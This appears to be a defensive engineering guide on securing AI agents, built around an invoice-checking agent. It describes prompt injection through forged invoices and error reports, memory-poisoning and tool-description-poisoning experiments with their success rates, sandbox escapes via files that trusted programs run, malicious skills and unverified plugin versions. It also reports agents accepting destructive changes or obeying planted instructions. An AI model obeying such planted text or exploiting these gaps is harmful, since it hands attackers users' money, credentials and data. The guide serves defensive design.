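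YoloFS also writes each change to a journal. By default, it adds a marker after every command and shows the agent which files the command changed. The agent can then return to any earlier marker. If the agent changes a stored file again, YoloFS keeps the previous version. The agent can't commit its changes to the real filesystem. At the end, the user reviews the overall changes and either commits or discards them.

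Undo is useless once an agent has read a secret, so YoloFS protects secrets with rules attached to paths. A rule can allow access, deny it, limit it to reading, or have YoloFS ask the user. When a program tries to open a file under an "ask" rule, YoloFS pauses the program and asks the user for permission, naming the file. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access.

The researchers tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. For example, a tool that should only have checked code for errors also deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot each let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. Gemini CLI did so in nine and failed to run the command in the other two. Codex asked the user each time, but its requests didn't reveal the hidden effect. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks.

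In the other three, the model saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied a project to a new folder and then deleted the source folder, and the model assumed this was normal. The files could be recovered because nobody had committed the changes. These projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the list of changes was short and any odd entry was easy to spot.

A second test used 112 ordinary file operations, such as copying or deleting a single file:

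| Agent | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the interruptions for Claude Code but didn't reduce them for Codex. Software answered the requests in these tests, so they don't show whether people would catch a bad change in the final review. In a separate speed test based on work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS had to commit more than 100,000 files, far more than anyone would review one by one. A company could use code to filter the changes so that a person sees only deletions, changes outside the expected folder and changes to settings.

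### Files that become instructions

Like Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI load standing instructions from a project's files (CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md, respectively). Barbaste and colleagues found that several harnesses also load such files from subfolders while the agent is working. In OpenCode and Mistral Vibe, reading a file can load an AGENTS.md from the folders around it. If a supplier sent a zipped folder containing an AGENTS.md and the clerk unpacked it in the workspace, a harness like this could give the supplier's text the same authority as a company rule.

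Harnesses handle this risk differently. Gemini CLI loads project instruction files only from folders the user has marked as trusted. Hermes searches each file for patterns typical of prompt injection and blocks the whole file if it finds one. Pi loads instruction files even from projects the user hasn't trusted, and its developers say they cannot protect against injection by this route. For the invoice agent, the simplest solution is to turn off automatic discovery and load one named file that the agent cannot edit.

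Long-term memory carries the same risk from one job to the next. It consists of notes that the harness saves and puts in the context of later sessions. A note that a supplier uses decimal commas, for example, could be useful to the invoice agent. But a false note such as "this supplier has changed banks" would come back every week, long after the PDF it came from had left the context.

Codex, Gemini CLI and Hermes differ in who writes these notes and who checks them:

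| Harness | Who writes memory | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | A model extracts notes from recent sessions, and a sub-agent merges them into files | The sub-agent |
| Gemini CLI | The model edits memory files directly, and a sub-agent proposes further changes from past sessions | The user reviews the sub-agent's proposals |
| Hermes | The model writes to two files of at most 2,200 and 1,375 characters | Software scans for signs of injection |

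Codex keeps a Git record of the memory files and runs its merging sub-agent without network access. The lack of network access limits what the sub-agent can do, but a false note can still affect a later session that has network access. In Gemini CLI, proposals from past sessions go to an inbox for a person to review before they enter memory. However, the model can also edit the memory files with its ordinary edit tool, bypassing the inbox. Hermes keeps its files short enough for a person to read in a couple of minutes. Its scan can catch text that looks like an attack, but it can't tell a plain false statement about a bank account from a true one.

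### An experiment with corrupted memory

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, measured how strongly a bad note in memory affects an agent. They built agents with LangChain and LlamaIndex, using GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each framework, they took 36 real tools and gave each one a safe and a risky version. The system prompt favored the safe version. They then planted a preference for the risky version in the agent's memory, cleared the conversation and gave the agent an ordinary task.

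The agents chose the risky tool in 97.2% to 100% of tests when the planted note was in memory, and never when memory was empty or held only harmless notes. Notes that told the agent to do steps in an unsafe order, such as making a transfer before the audit, worked in 52.8% to 69.4% of tests. Correcting the agent in conversation didn't help, because the note stayed in memory and the agent retrieved it again for the next task. Fixing the problem requires deleting the note.

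The system prompt in the main test also told the models to put stored preferences ahead of default guidelines, which favours the attack. In LangChain, removing that instruction lowered the attack success rate only to 94.4% for two of the models and left the third at 100%. Adding 100 harmless notes had a similarly small effect. Summarising each conversation before saving it helped more. The planted preference then reached memory in only 61% to 64% of cases, though the attack succeeded in all of those.

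The researchers also tried keeping the developer's rules and the user's preferences in separate stores, with an instruction that rules take priority. The attack success rate fell to 2.8% for Claude in LangChain but stayed at 100% for Gemini in LlamaIndex. A company can't rely on a defence whose effectiveness varies so much with the model and framework.

The attacker in this experiment could talk to the agent, whereas a supplier can only send it documents. The high rates therefore measure how strongly a note influences the agent once it is in memory, not how often a PDF could put one there. They are still a good reason to keep memory free of anything that determines where money goes, and to let the invoice agent store only things like number formats.

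### Files that other programs trust

Memory affects the agent's own later sessions, but a file can also affect other programs on the computer, many of which run without a sandbox. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven cases that the company Pillar Security found in Codex, Gemini CLI and two code editors, Cursor and Google's Antigravity. In almost all of them, the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or loaded it, so the agent didn't need to break through the sandbox.

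Programming projects are full of such files. A project's settings can tell an editor which commands to run when it opens the project, or which copy of Python to use. Developers built these features on the assumption that a person had written the settings. Cohen and colleagues published the cases in July 2026, together with the vendors' responses:

| Design error | Product | Response |
|---|---|---|
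| A Python extension outside the sandbox ran a copy of Python that the agent could modify | Cursor | Fixed |
| Path rules recognised Git's data folder only by its usual name | Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| The editor ran commands from a settings file in the workspace | Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| The editor later ran tasks from a settings file that the agent could write | Antigravity | Google lowered the severity rating |
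| The sandbox blocked a list of operations and allowed everything else | Antigravity | Google lowered the severity rating |
| The harness approved a Git command by its name without checking its options | Codex | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty for a high-severity flaw |
| The agent could contact Docker, a background program with wide access to the computer | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Fixed |

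Google lowered the rating because an attacker would first have to deceive the user or get them to trust a project with hidden instructions. That is a real obstacle, but developers often open other people's projects, and an agent reads much more of each project than its user does. Pillar sells software that monitors this kind of handover between programs, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. But the fixes for five of the seven cases suggest that the vendors took most of the findings seriously.

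Cohen and colleagues recommend that a sandbox deny everything by default, and that a person approve any change to a file that can trigger a program. They also recommend running helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent and recording which files the agent wrote. Giving the agent a working copy would also help, because programs outside it can't find the agent's files until someone accepts the changes. But that person still has to recognise a settings file that runs commands.

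Suppose an invoice agent has read-only access to the ledger, but the accounting system imports every payment file that appears in a shared folder. If the agent can write to that folder, it can create payments without using its ledger credential. Before the company gives the agent a writable folder, it should list every program that reads from it, including backup scripts, scheduled imports and spreadsheets with macros. The agent's reports can go in a folder that none of these programs reads, and a clerk can move a file to the import folder after checking it.

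## Connecting APIs, credentials and third-party extensions

File tools mostly confine an agent to one computer, but an API lets it act on other systems. Anyone who can steer the agent can then do whatever its credentials permit on those systems.

### One API call from start to finish

Suppose the invoice agent has a tool called `get_purchase`, which takes an order number. The model reads order number 4471 on an invoice and calls the tool. The harness compares the arguments with the tool's definition and rejects the call if the number is missing or the model has added a field. It then applies rules that the definition can't express, such as requiring that order 4471 belong to the supplier whose invoice the agent is checking.

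Next, the harness builds the request. The accounting system's address is hard-coded in the tool, and the harness encodes the order number so that it can only be read as a value. If the tool inserted the model's text into the address unchecked, a malformed order number could turn a request for one purchase into a request for something else.

The harness then fetches the API key from the company's secret store and attaches it to the request. The key never enters the context, so the model can't repeat it in an email. The accounting system uses the key to identify the calling account (authentication) and to check whether that account may read purchases (authorisation). It receives only the key and the request, so it can't determine whether the finance manager, the model or a line in a PDF prompted the lookup.

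An API's reply might contain 60 fields, including the supplier's bank details. The harness should pass the model only the fields the task needs, such as quantities, prices and the email address on file, because the model can't leak a field it never received. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) attributes both prompt injection and ordinary software flaws in MCP tools to poor validation of the data that passes through those tools.

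When an API request can change data, a lost reply makes it risky to retry. If the agent tries to record a credit note and the connection fails before the reply arrives, the harness has no confirmation that the ledger changed, and a second attempt might record the credit twice. Many APIs accept an idempotency key, a unique value that marks both attempts as the same action, and ignore the repeat. The harness should generate this key, because the model might create a new one when it retries.

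### Narrow tools, general tools and MCP servers

The `get_purchase` tool can do only one thing, so a developer must write a separate tool for each additional action. A general HTTP tool avoids this work by letting the model choose the address, the content and the method, such as GET to read data or POST to submit it. The harness can restrict which addresses the model may use, but a single address often allows both harmless and harmful actions. Even a GET request can send data out, because the model can include the data in the address.

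With an MCP server, the company uses tools that somebody else wrote. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the protocol works. When the harness connects to a server, it receives the names and descriptions of the server's tools and adds them to the model's context. If the model calls one of these tools, the harness forwards the call to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result.

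| | Narrow tool | General HTTP tool | MCP server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides which actions are possible | The developer | The model, within the harness's limits | The server's author |
| Who writes the description in the context | The developer | The developer | The server's author |
| What the harness can easily check | Every argument, against company rules | The address and method | Arguments, against a definition that the server supplied |
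| Main drawback | Each action needs its own tool | The model can reach actions that nobody considered | The company has to review someone else's code and text |

MCP makes it easy to connect more tools than a task needs. Simon Willison's *Codex Tool Reference* (2026) lists 232 tools in a single Codex session on 31 August 2026, including 89 for GitHub and 21 for Gmail. Few users would read that many descriptions, and Bolin notes that a server can change its list of tools while running.

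Codex users can choose which of a server's tools to enable and set an approval rule for each, according to OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol*. A user could limit the invoice agent to the tool that reads purchases. But the server would still hold its original credential, so a flaw in that tool could expose everything the credential gives access to.

Approval rules can also depend on information from the server. According to OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation*, Codex always requests approval for an MCP call if the tool is labeled "destructive". The server supplies that label, and its author may omit it by mistake or on purpose. Builders should therefore set approvals for each tool according to what it can actually do.

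### Whether Codex's sandbox covers MCP tools

When Bolin described Codex in January 2026, its sandbox didn't cover MCP tools. OpenAI left them out on purpose. According to a change to Codex's documentation, *Update README.md (#2564)*, users configure and trust these tools themselves, and the tools often need to reach outside services.

OpenAI has since added ways to narrow the gap. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI MCP Sandbox-State Metadata* (2026) describes how Codex can send an MCP server the sandbox limits that apply. Codex sends them only to servers that request them, and the server still has to apply them. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, November 2026) includes an example of running an MCP server in the sandbox with a separate command. A builder who hasn't set this up should assume the server runs outside the sandbox.

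GitHub Copilot's local sandbox became generally available in October 2026. According to GitHub (2026), it can cover local MCP servers where the software supports it, and companies can require their developers to use it.

A sandbox around an MCP server restricts the files and network addresses the server can reach, but it can't control what happens at the addresses it allows. If the server's key permits changes to the ledger, the server can make them from inside the sandbox.

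### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its authority for someone who lacks that authority. For example, a supplier can't log in to a company's ledger, but the agent that handles the company's invoices can, and it reads what the supplier writes. Access control doesn't stop an agent that follows a planted instruction, because the request comes from an account with the right permissions.

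The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports a June 2026 case involving Sentry, a service that collects software error reports. Researchers at Tenet found that a fake error report could get a programming agent to run harmful code, with access to cloud keys and GitHub credentials. Firewalls and access controls didn't catch the attack because every step was authorised. The agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. Sentry added a filter for one specific attack text but declined to fix the underlying problem, which it called "technically not defensible".

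For the invoice agent, the damage depends on its accounting credential. Suppose a forged invoice contains a hidden instruction to replace a supplier's bank account number, and the model follows it:

| Credential | Request to change bank details | Request for another supplier's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the accounting system | Succeeds, and the next payment goes to the attacker | Succeeds |
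| Read access to the whole ledger | Fails | Succeeds |
| Read access to one supplier's purchases | Fails | Fails |

If the agent has full access, the accounting log shows its change as a valid one by an authorised account. The company might not notice until the real supplier complains about a missing payment. If the agent has only read access, it can still put the false account number in its report, where a clerk might believe it.

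Read access to the whole ledger also exposes the company's other information. If the attacker is a real supplier, their address is on file, so the harness would let the agent email them a competitor's prices. A credential limited to one supplier's purchases prevents this, provided the context and files contain no other supplier's data. The harness must identify the supplier from something the attacker doesn't control, such as the folder where the clerk saved the invoice. If it used the name printed in the PDF, the attacker could choose whose purchases the agent reads.

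The agent should also have its own account instead of using the finance manager's. The log then shows which changes the agent made, and the company can revoke the agent's access without locking out the manager. OpenAI lists agent identity among the measures it combines to run persistent agents.

### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

Many APIs don't offer a credential limited to one supplier's purchases. The company can instead put the API behind a proxy, a program that checks the agent's requests and forwards only those it allows. The proxy can also hold the real credential, so the agent's Python code never has access to it. Any script the model writes in the sandbox can read a key stored there, and network limits don't prevent a leak if the script can send the key to a permitted address.

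According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, Claude Code on the web runs each session in an isolated cloud sandbox and uses a proxy for Git. The Git program in the sandbox has a limited credential that identifies it to the proxy. The proxy checks the credential and the contents of each request, for example to ensure that the agent sends changes only to the configured branch (a separate line of work within a project). It then attaches the real access token and forwards the request to GitHub.

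An attacker who took over the sandbox could steal the limited credential but not the GitHub token. They could still use the agent to send harmful code to the permitted branch, because the proxy allows that operation. Someone therefore has to review the branch before merging it.

A proxy for the invoice agent's ledger could work like this:

```
request arrives from the sandbox with a session credential

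if the session credential is invalid or expired:     refuse
if the request is anything except "read purchase":   refuse
if the purchase belongs to another supplier:         refuse
attach the real ledger key and forward the request
remove bank details from the reply
log the request and return the reply
```

The proxy limits the agent to one supplier's purchases, but the real key still has broad access to the ledger, so the proxy needs to run where the agent can't change its code or read its memory. It also needs to interpret each request exactly as the accounting system does. If the proxy treated a request as a lookup but the accounting system treated it as a change, the change would get through.

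Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while a setup script installs software, then removes them before the agent starts work. This requires no proxy, but it only suits secrets that the agent doesn't need later. It wouldn't suit the invoice agent, which has to query the ledger throughout its job.

### Extensions as a supply chain

A company that installs an extension relies on everyone who can change it. The author writes it, a hosting site stores it, a marketplace lists it, and an updater may later replace it. An attacker who controls any of these can affect every agent that uses the extension.

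Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) reports that in August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and the maker of Cursor published a common format for plugins, which can bundle skills with MCP server settings. The shared format lets both legitimate authors and attackers reach several agents with one package. Red Hat (2026) warns that Claude Code plugins run without a sandbox and that every component inherits all of the user's permissions. A plugin that formats reports could therefore read the user's private keys.

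### Misleading tool descriptions

An MCP server can influence an agent even if the agent never runs any of the server's tools, because the tool descriptions are already in the agent's context. In a tool poisoning attack, a description contains instructions unrelated to the tool. For example, a currency converter's description might include a false rule about where the agent should send email.

Wang and colleagues built MCPTox to measure how often attacks through poisoned tool descriptions work. Using 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, they created 1,348 test cases with the help of language models and checked each by hand. Each case combined a harmless user request with a poisoned tool description, which the researchers added alongside the server's genuine tools. An attack succeeded if the model called a genuine tool to perform the harmful action.

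The researchers tested 20 model settings, counting the Qwen3 models separately with and without reasoning. On average, 36.5% of the attacks succeeded. Success rates ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed one argument of a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Attacks that led the model to make an unrelated call averaged 26.7% or 36.7%, depending on how the user's request triggered them.

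All four Qwen3 models were more vulnerable with reasoning turned on. For Qwen3-32B, the attack success rate rose from 23.7% to 58.5%. Wang and colleagues argue that more capable models are often easier to attack because they follow instructions better, but some of their results don't fit this pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 34.3%, less than half that of o1-mini, and Qwen3-14B was less vulnerable than the smaller Qwen3-8B.

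Models almost never recognised the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. When attacks failed, it was usually because the model ignored the planted instruction.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may behave differently. The tests also ended when the model produced its tool call, so they didn't include a harness that could block the call. The invoice agent's harness sends email only to addresses on file, so it would stop a poisoned description from redirecting a message to a stranger. A sandbox around the malicious server wouldn't stop this, because the company's own email tool would send the message.

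It is unclear how common poisoned descriptions are. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a scanner found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 83 randomly chosen servers, or only about five servers.

Wang and colleagues suggest scanning tool descriptions for suspicious commands and checking each tool call against the user's request. However, a scanner can miss a false rule that reads like ordinary documentation. A company with only a few tools can do better by writing its own descriptions and having the harness use them instead of the server's. The harness should also refuse to load a tool whose definition has changed since the last review. Neither measure protects against instructions planted in the server's results.

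### Malicious skills

A skill gives its author even more influence than a tool description does, because the agent is supposed to follow the skill's instructions. Most OpenClaw users install skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, examines more than 3,016 OpenClaw skills, using a language model to summarise what each one would do. VirusTotal found hundreds with malicious characteristics. Some were only badly written, with flaws such as passwords in the code, but others were deliberate attacks. One publisher had uploaded 314 malicious skills.

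One of these skills was presented as a Yahoo Finance tool. Its setup instructions had users download and run a program from elsewhere, which on a Mac stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. No antivirus program flagged the skill, because antivirus software looks for harmful code and the package contained almost no code.

Other studies cover more skills, but they count different things. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) counts only skills whose malicious behaviour the researchers confirmed. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) looks for skills that hide an attack behind a useful function. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), whose main result *SkillProbe* (2026) summarises, looks for security vulnerabilities, including accidental ones. *Context Matters* (2026) compares how many skills the marketplaces' own scanners report as suspicious.

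| Source | Skills examined | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | More than 3,016 | Malicious characteristics, according to a language model | Hundreds |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | At least one vulnerability | 26.1% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | Confirmed malicious behaviour | 157 |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | Hidden attacks among flagged skills that people reviewed | 82 |
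| *Context Matters* | Three marketplaces | Skills that scanners report as suspicious | 6% to 46.8% |

The 157 confirmed skills are about 0.16% of the researchers' sample, while one prolific publisher accounts for about a tenth of VirusTotal's. VirusTotal examined skills for a single agent during an active campaign, which partly explains the gap. The confirmed count is also a minimum, because marketplaces may have removed some malicious skills before the researchers collected their data. The range from 6% to 46.8% suggests that some marketplace scanners raise many false alarms, so users may learn to ignore them.

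A few publishers can cause much of the harm. *Do Not Mention This to the User* attributes 54.1% of the malicious activity to one attacker, who often imitated known brands. Blocking a publisher therefore helps more than deleting skills individually, although an attacker can open another account. The marketplaces removed all 157 malicious skills after the researchers reported them.

ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal and its own scanner after the attacks in February 2026. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five harmful skills available there between February and May. One contained a file too large for the scanners to process in full. A marketplace can prevent this by rejecting any skill it can't scan completely.

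Another of the five skills offered financial advice. It loaded its recommendations from the publisher's website, and its instructions required the agent to always use links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time, so reviewers couldn't tell from the skill's files what it would recommend later. ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

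Once an agent has loaded a malicious skill, the model is unlikely to provide much protection. Vaughan cites a test of 2,826 adversarial skills in which attacks succeeded about 96% of the time on Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% on Qwen Code. Scanners that run alongside the agent have gaps too. VirusTotal (2026) describes one that lets the agent continue by default if it can't reach VirusTotal. Its optional blocking applies only to exact copies of files that VirusTotal has already flagged, so it would miss a slightly altered file.

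### Plugin versions that agents didn't verify

A review is useful only if the agent installs the reviewed code. Marketplaces therefore pin each plugin to one exact version by recording that version's identifier. Git calculates the identifier from the version's contents and history, so different code should have a different identifier.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code. The agent would install that code and report it as the pinned version, and the code would run with the user's permissions.

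Trent (2026) points out in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so a harmless plugin could become malicious without the user doing anything. The attacker would need control of the plugin's repository, which is a real obstacle, but according to AIR, attackers had already taken over the repositories behind 925 skills.

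The fix takes one line of code, according to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026). After downloading a plugin, the agent compares the version on disk with the pinned identifier and stops if they differ. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot, and Google had decided not to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

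AIR benefits from the publicity because it sells security products for agents and says its own marketplace customers were safe, but the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI support its finding. AIR also argues that marketplaces can't solve the problem alone, because they can limit which hosting sites they accept but only the agent can check what it has installed.

Verifying a pin confirms only that the agent has the version somebody reviewed. The reviewer may have missed an attack, and a plugin can still download instructions or code when it runs, as the financial skill on ClawHub did. For the invoice agent, the company could keep reviewed copies of its few extensions in its own repository, turn off automatic updates and block downloads during a job. Somebody would then have to review and install each security update, because a pinned extension keeps its flaws until it is updated.

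## Running the model's Python in a sandbox

A company can review a plugin before the agent loads it, but nobody has reviewed a script that the model wrote a second ago. The invoice agent writes one for nearly every invoice, because a Python interpreter is more reliable at arithmetic than a language model. For the order of paper, the script might be:

```python
from decimal import Decimal

net = 40 * Decimal("11.50")
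expected = net * Decimal("1.20")
print(expected, Decimal("600.00") - expected)
```

It prints 552.0000, the total the company expected, and 48.0000, the amount the supplier overcharged. `Decimal` keeps amounts of money exact, whereas Python's ordinary decimal numbers can contain tiny rounding errors.

### From script to result

The model's tool call contains the script as text. The simplest harness would run that text inside its own Python process, where the script could read the harness's memory, including any API keys. *Generative AI Models* (2024) describes a web application that solves maths problems by running model-written code. An attacker could phrase a problem so that the model writes code to encrypt the application's database or return its contents. A harness should instead start a separate Python process in a sandbox:

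```
create an empty sandbox with no network and no credentials
copy in the script and a read-only file of the invoice's figures
start Python with limits on memory, processes and disk space
wait up to 10 seconds
if Python is still running:   kill it and everything it started
collect printed text, error messages and exit code
cut the text to a fixed length
destroy the sandbox
return the text to the model
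```

The new process must not inherit the harness's environment variables, which are named settings where developers often store keys. Barbaste and colleagues found that Gemini CLI removes variables that look like credentials before each command. Starting with an empty list of variables is safer because a filter can miss a key with an unusual name.

The time limit has to cover every process the script starts. If a harness stopped only Python, a program the script had launched could keep running in the background. Mini-SWE-Agent kills the whole process group when time runs out.

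A script's printed output, like a sub-agent's answer, deserves no more trust than the data it came from, because it may include a line from a supplier's PDF.

Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* describes how ChatGPT's Data Analyst handled these steps in 2024 tests by the security company Trend Micro. If a conversation needed code or a file upload, OpenAI's system started a Docker container running Debian Linux. A small web server in the container received the model's Python, passed it to a Jupyter kernel and sent back the result. A Jupyter kernel is a Python process that stays alive between scripts, so a later script can use an earlier one's variables. Uploaded files went into the folder `/mnt/data`. The system reset the container at the end of the session, which could last several hours.

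A long session is convenient for data analysis, but it gives a bad script time to affect later work. Park showed that a script could start a background program that kept running and altered documents the user uploaded afterwards. The design error was allowing processes to outlive the script, and Park recommends disabling or restricting such processes.

In June 2024, Trend Micro also found that an Excel file with a hyperlink caused an error that the web server didn't handle properly. The flaw was gone by December. Park recommends checking files when they enter the sandbox and when they leave it. The invoice agent doesn't need variables from the previous invoice, so its harness can use a new sandbox for each script.

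### What code adds to a fixed list of tools

Each call to the file reader opens one file, and the harness checks the path first. A Python script can list a folder, open every file in it, combine the contents and start other programs in one tool call. Python's standard library also has functions for sending email, connecting to websites and deleting files, so an agent with Python can delete files even if the company deliberately left out a delete tool.

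The harness can inspect a script before running it, but may miss file names that the script assembles or code that it loads while running. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that a harness can check a tool call's arguments but cannot see or control the process that the call starts. The operating system therefore has to enforce the limits, as with files. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, likewise treats the model as an "untrusted code generator".

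Ordinary mistakes can also do damage. An infinite loop can occupy a processor all night, and a script that keeps writing to a log can fill the disk.

A narrow tool could replace Python for ordinary invoices. It would take the line items, tax rate and total, and report any difference. The agent would run fewer scripts but still need the sandbox for unusual cases, such as an invoice with two tax rates and a discount above 100 boxes.

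### Isolation methods

Programs ask the operating system's kernel for files, memory and network connections through requests named system calls. A flaw in the kernel can let a program escape its limits. Isolation methods therefore differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the script can reach. (The host is the computer that runs the sandbox.)

| Method | What it shares with the host | What it stops | Cost |
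|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions inside Python | The process, its memory and the kernel | Accidental use of blocked functions | Almost none, but scripts can often get around it |
| Process sandbox (Bubblewrap, Seatbelt) | The kernel | Access to files and addresses outside the rules | Very little speed; little setup |
| Container (Docker) | The kernel | Access to the host's files, processes and network, if set up well | Little speed; someone has to maintain the container's software |
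| gVisor | The kernel, but through far fewer requests | Most direct attacks on the host's kernel | Much slower when a program opens many files |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | The hardware and the software that divides it | Direct attacks on the host's kernel | Each machine needs its own kernel and disk image |
| WebAssembly | The program that runs it, such as a browser | Use of anything that program doesn't provide | Some Python packages need a special version |

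Restrictions inside Python remove functions or block libraries. They are weak because a Python program can inspect the interpreter's own objects and may find another way to call a blocked function.

Bubblewrap gives a process its own view of files and the network on Linux, while Seatbelt limits a process to a list of permitted operations on macOS. A container works much like Bubblewrap but includes its own programs and libraries, so a script runs the same way on every computer.

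gVisor adds a layer that handles most system calls itself instead of passing them to the host's kernel. According to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, pure calculation runs at about full speed, simple system calls take about twice as long, and work that constantly opens and closes files can be 10 to 200 times slower.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Firecracker simulates very few hardware devices for its virtual machines, which leaves fewer places for flaws that would let an attacker escape. It can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory.

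WebAssembly is a program format for browsers and similar software. Park names ChatGPT's Canvas as an example. The script gets only the functions that the surrounding program provides, which may not include any access to the computer's files.

Anthropic rates both gVisor and virtual machines as excellent if the company sets them up correctly. NVIDIA prefers virtual machines and says that gVisor's guarantees may be weaker. The invoice agent's script mostly calculates and opens one file, so gVisor would hardly slow it down. Starting a new Firecracker virtual machine for each of 20 invoices would take at most 2.5 seconds in total, less than the model needs to write the scripts. Since strangers' PDFs influence the code, the company has good reason to choose gVisor or a virtual machine over an ordinary container.

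### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Every sandbox lets its programs use some files and network addresses, and Anthropic argues that limits on either fail without limits on the other. If the network is open, a script can send away anything the file rules let it read, such as a supplier's prices. A script without network access can still do harm if the files are open, because it can alter a program or settings file that other software later uses outside the sandbox, with full network access.

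A common way to limit network access is to remove the sandbox's own connection and leave a single channel to a proxy outside, which checks each requested address against a list. A proxy setting alone isn't enough, because some programs ignore it and try to connect directly. If the sandbox has no other connection, their attempts fail.

The proxy can usually read only the domain name that a program requests, because the traffic is encrypted. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that code may be able to give an approved name and still reach a different host. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can catch this, but the company then has to install the proxy's certificate in the sandbox and protect the proxy, since it can read everything passing through it.

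Code in a sandbox can leak data through name lookups, which are easy to overlook. The Domain Name System (DNS) converts names into numeric addresses, and the name in a lookup can carry data to whoever runs that domain. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service that runs agents' code, still allowed DNS lookups when a customer chose "no network access". Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust showed that an attacker could use these lookups to send data out and control the code remotely. A "no network" setting has to block lookups too, and a builder can test this by trying to look up a harmless name from inside the sandbox.

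Vercel sells sandboxes for agents' code with three network modes. The default allows unrestricted internet access, another allows only listed domains, and the third blocks all traffic, including DNS. Vercel applies the same domain rules to DNS as to other traffic, according to its *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*.

Vercel also lets a developer change the mode while a sandbox is running. The developer can open the network to install packages and close it before any untrusted code starts. This works only if the sandbox contains no private data while the network is open and the packages themselves are safe. The company can avoid opening the network for the invoice agent by installing in advance the few packages the agent needs.

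### Limits for the invoice agent's script

Anthropic's guide includes an example container with 2 GB of memory, two processors, at most 100 processes, a 100 MB temporary folder and no direct network access. That container holds an entire agent, so a script that adds up an invoice can manage with less:

| Resource | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One read-only file with the invoice's lines and the matching purchase | The script can't read or alter other suppliers' data |
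| Writable space | 20 MB in a temporary folder | A runaway script can't fill the disk |
| Network | None, including DNS | The harness has already fetched the purchase |
| Credentials | None | The script never contacts the ledger |
| User account | No administrator rights | The script can't change the sandbox's own settings |
| Memory | 512 MB | Enough for Python and a data library |
| Time | 10 seconds by the clock | The sum takes a fraction of a second |
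| Processes and threads | 20 | A script that keeps starting copies of itself soon stops |
| Output | 5,000 characters | The model needs a few figures, not a spreadsheet |

These numbers are starting points. The company should run old invoices through the sandbox, including its longest ones, and raise any limit that stops a legitimate script.

The time limit has to measure wall-clock time, because a script that is waiting uses no processor time. When the harness stops a script, it should report which limit the script hit so the model can write a better script. Each retry has to count towards the agent's step limit.

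Anthropic's example also forbids running program files from the temporary folder, so a script can't save a program there and launch it directly. But Python can still read and run Python code saved in that folder, so the other limits have to work no matter what code runs.

The harness should also refuse to run scripts if the sandbox fails to start. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. A setting makes this failure an error instead. An unattended agent needs that setting because nobody would see the warning.

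NVIDIA recommends destroying a sandbox after each task, or at least rebuilding it regularly, because old files and credentials accumulate in it. The invoice agent's sandbox lasts for one script, so a planted file or a price list left behind can't still be there when the agent processes the next supplier's invoice.

### Which harnesses isolate code

Four of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined provide isolation themselves, although Claude Code's is optional. Two let the user choose an isolated environment, and five have none built in:

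| Harness | Isolation for the code it runs |
|---|---|
| Codex | Bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS, processes with reduced rights on Windows |
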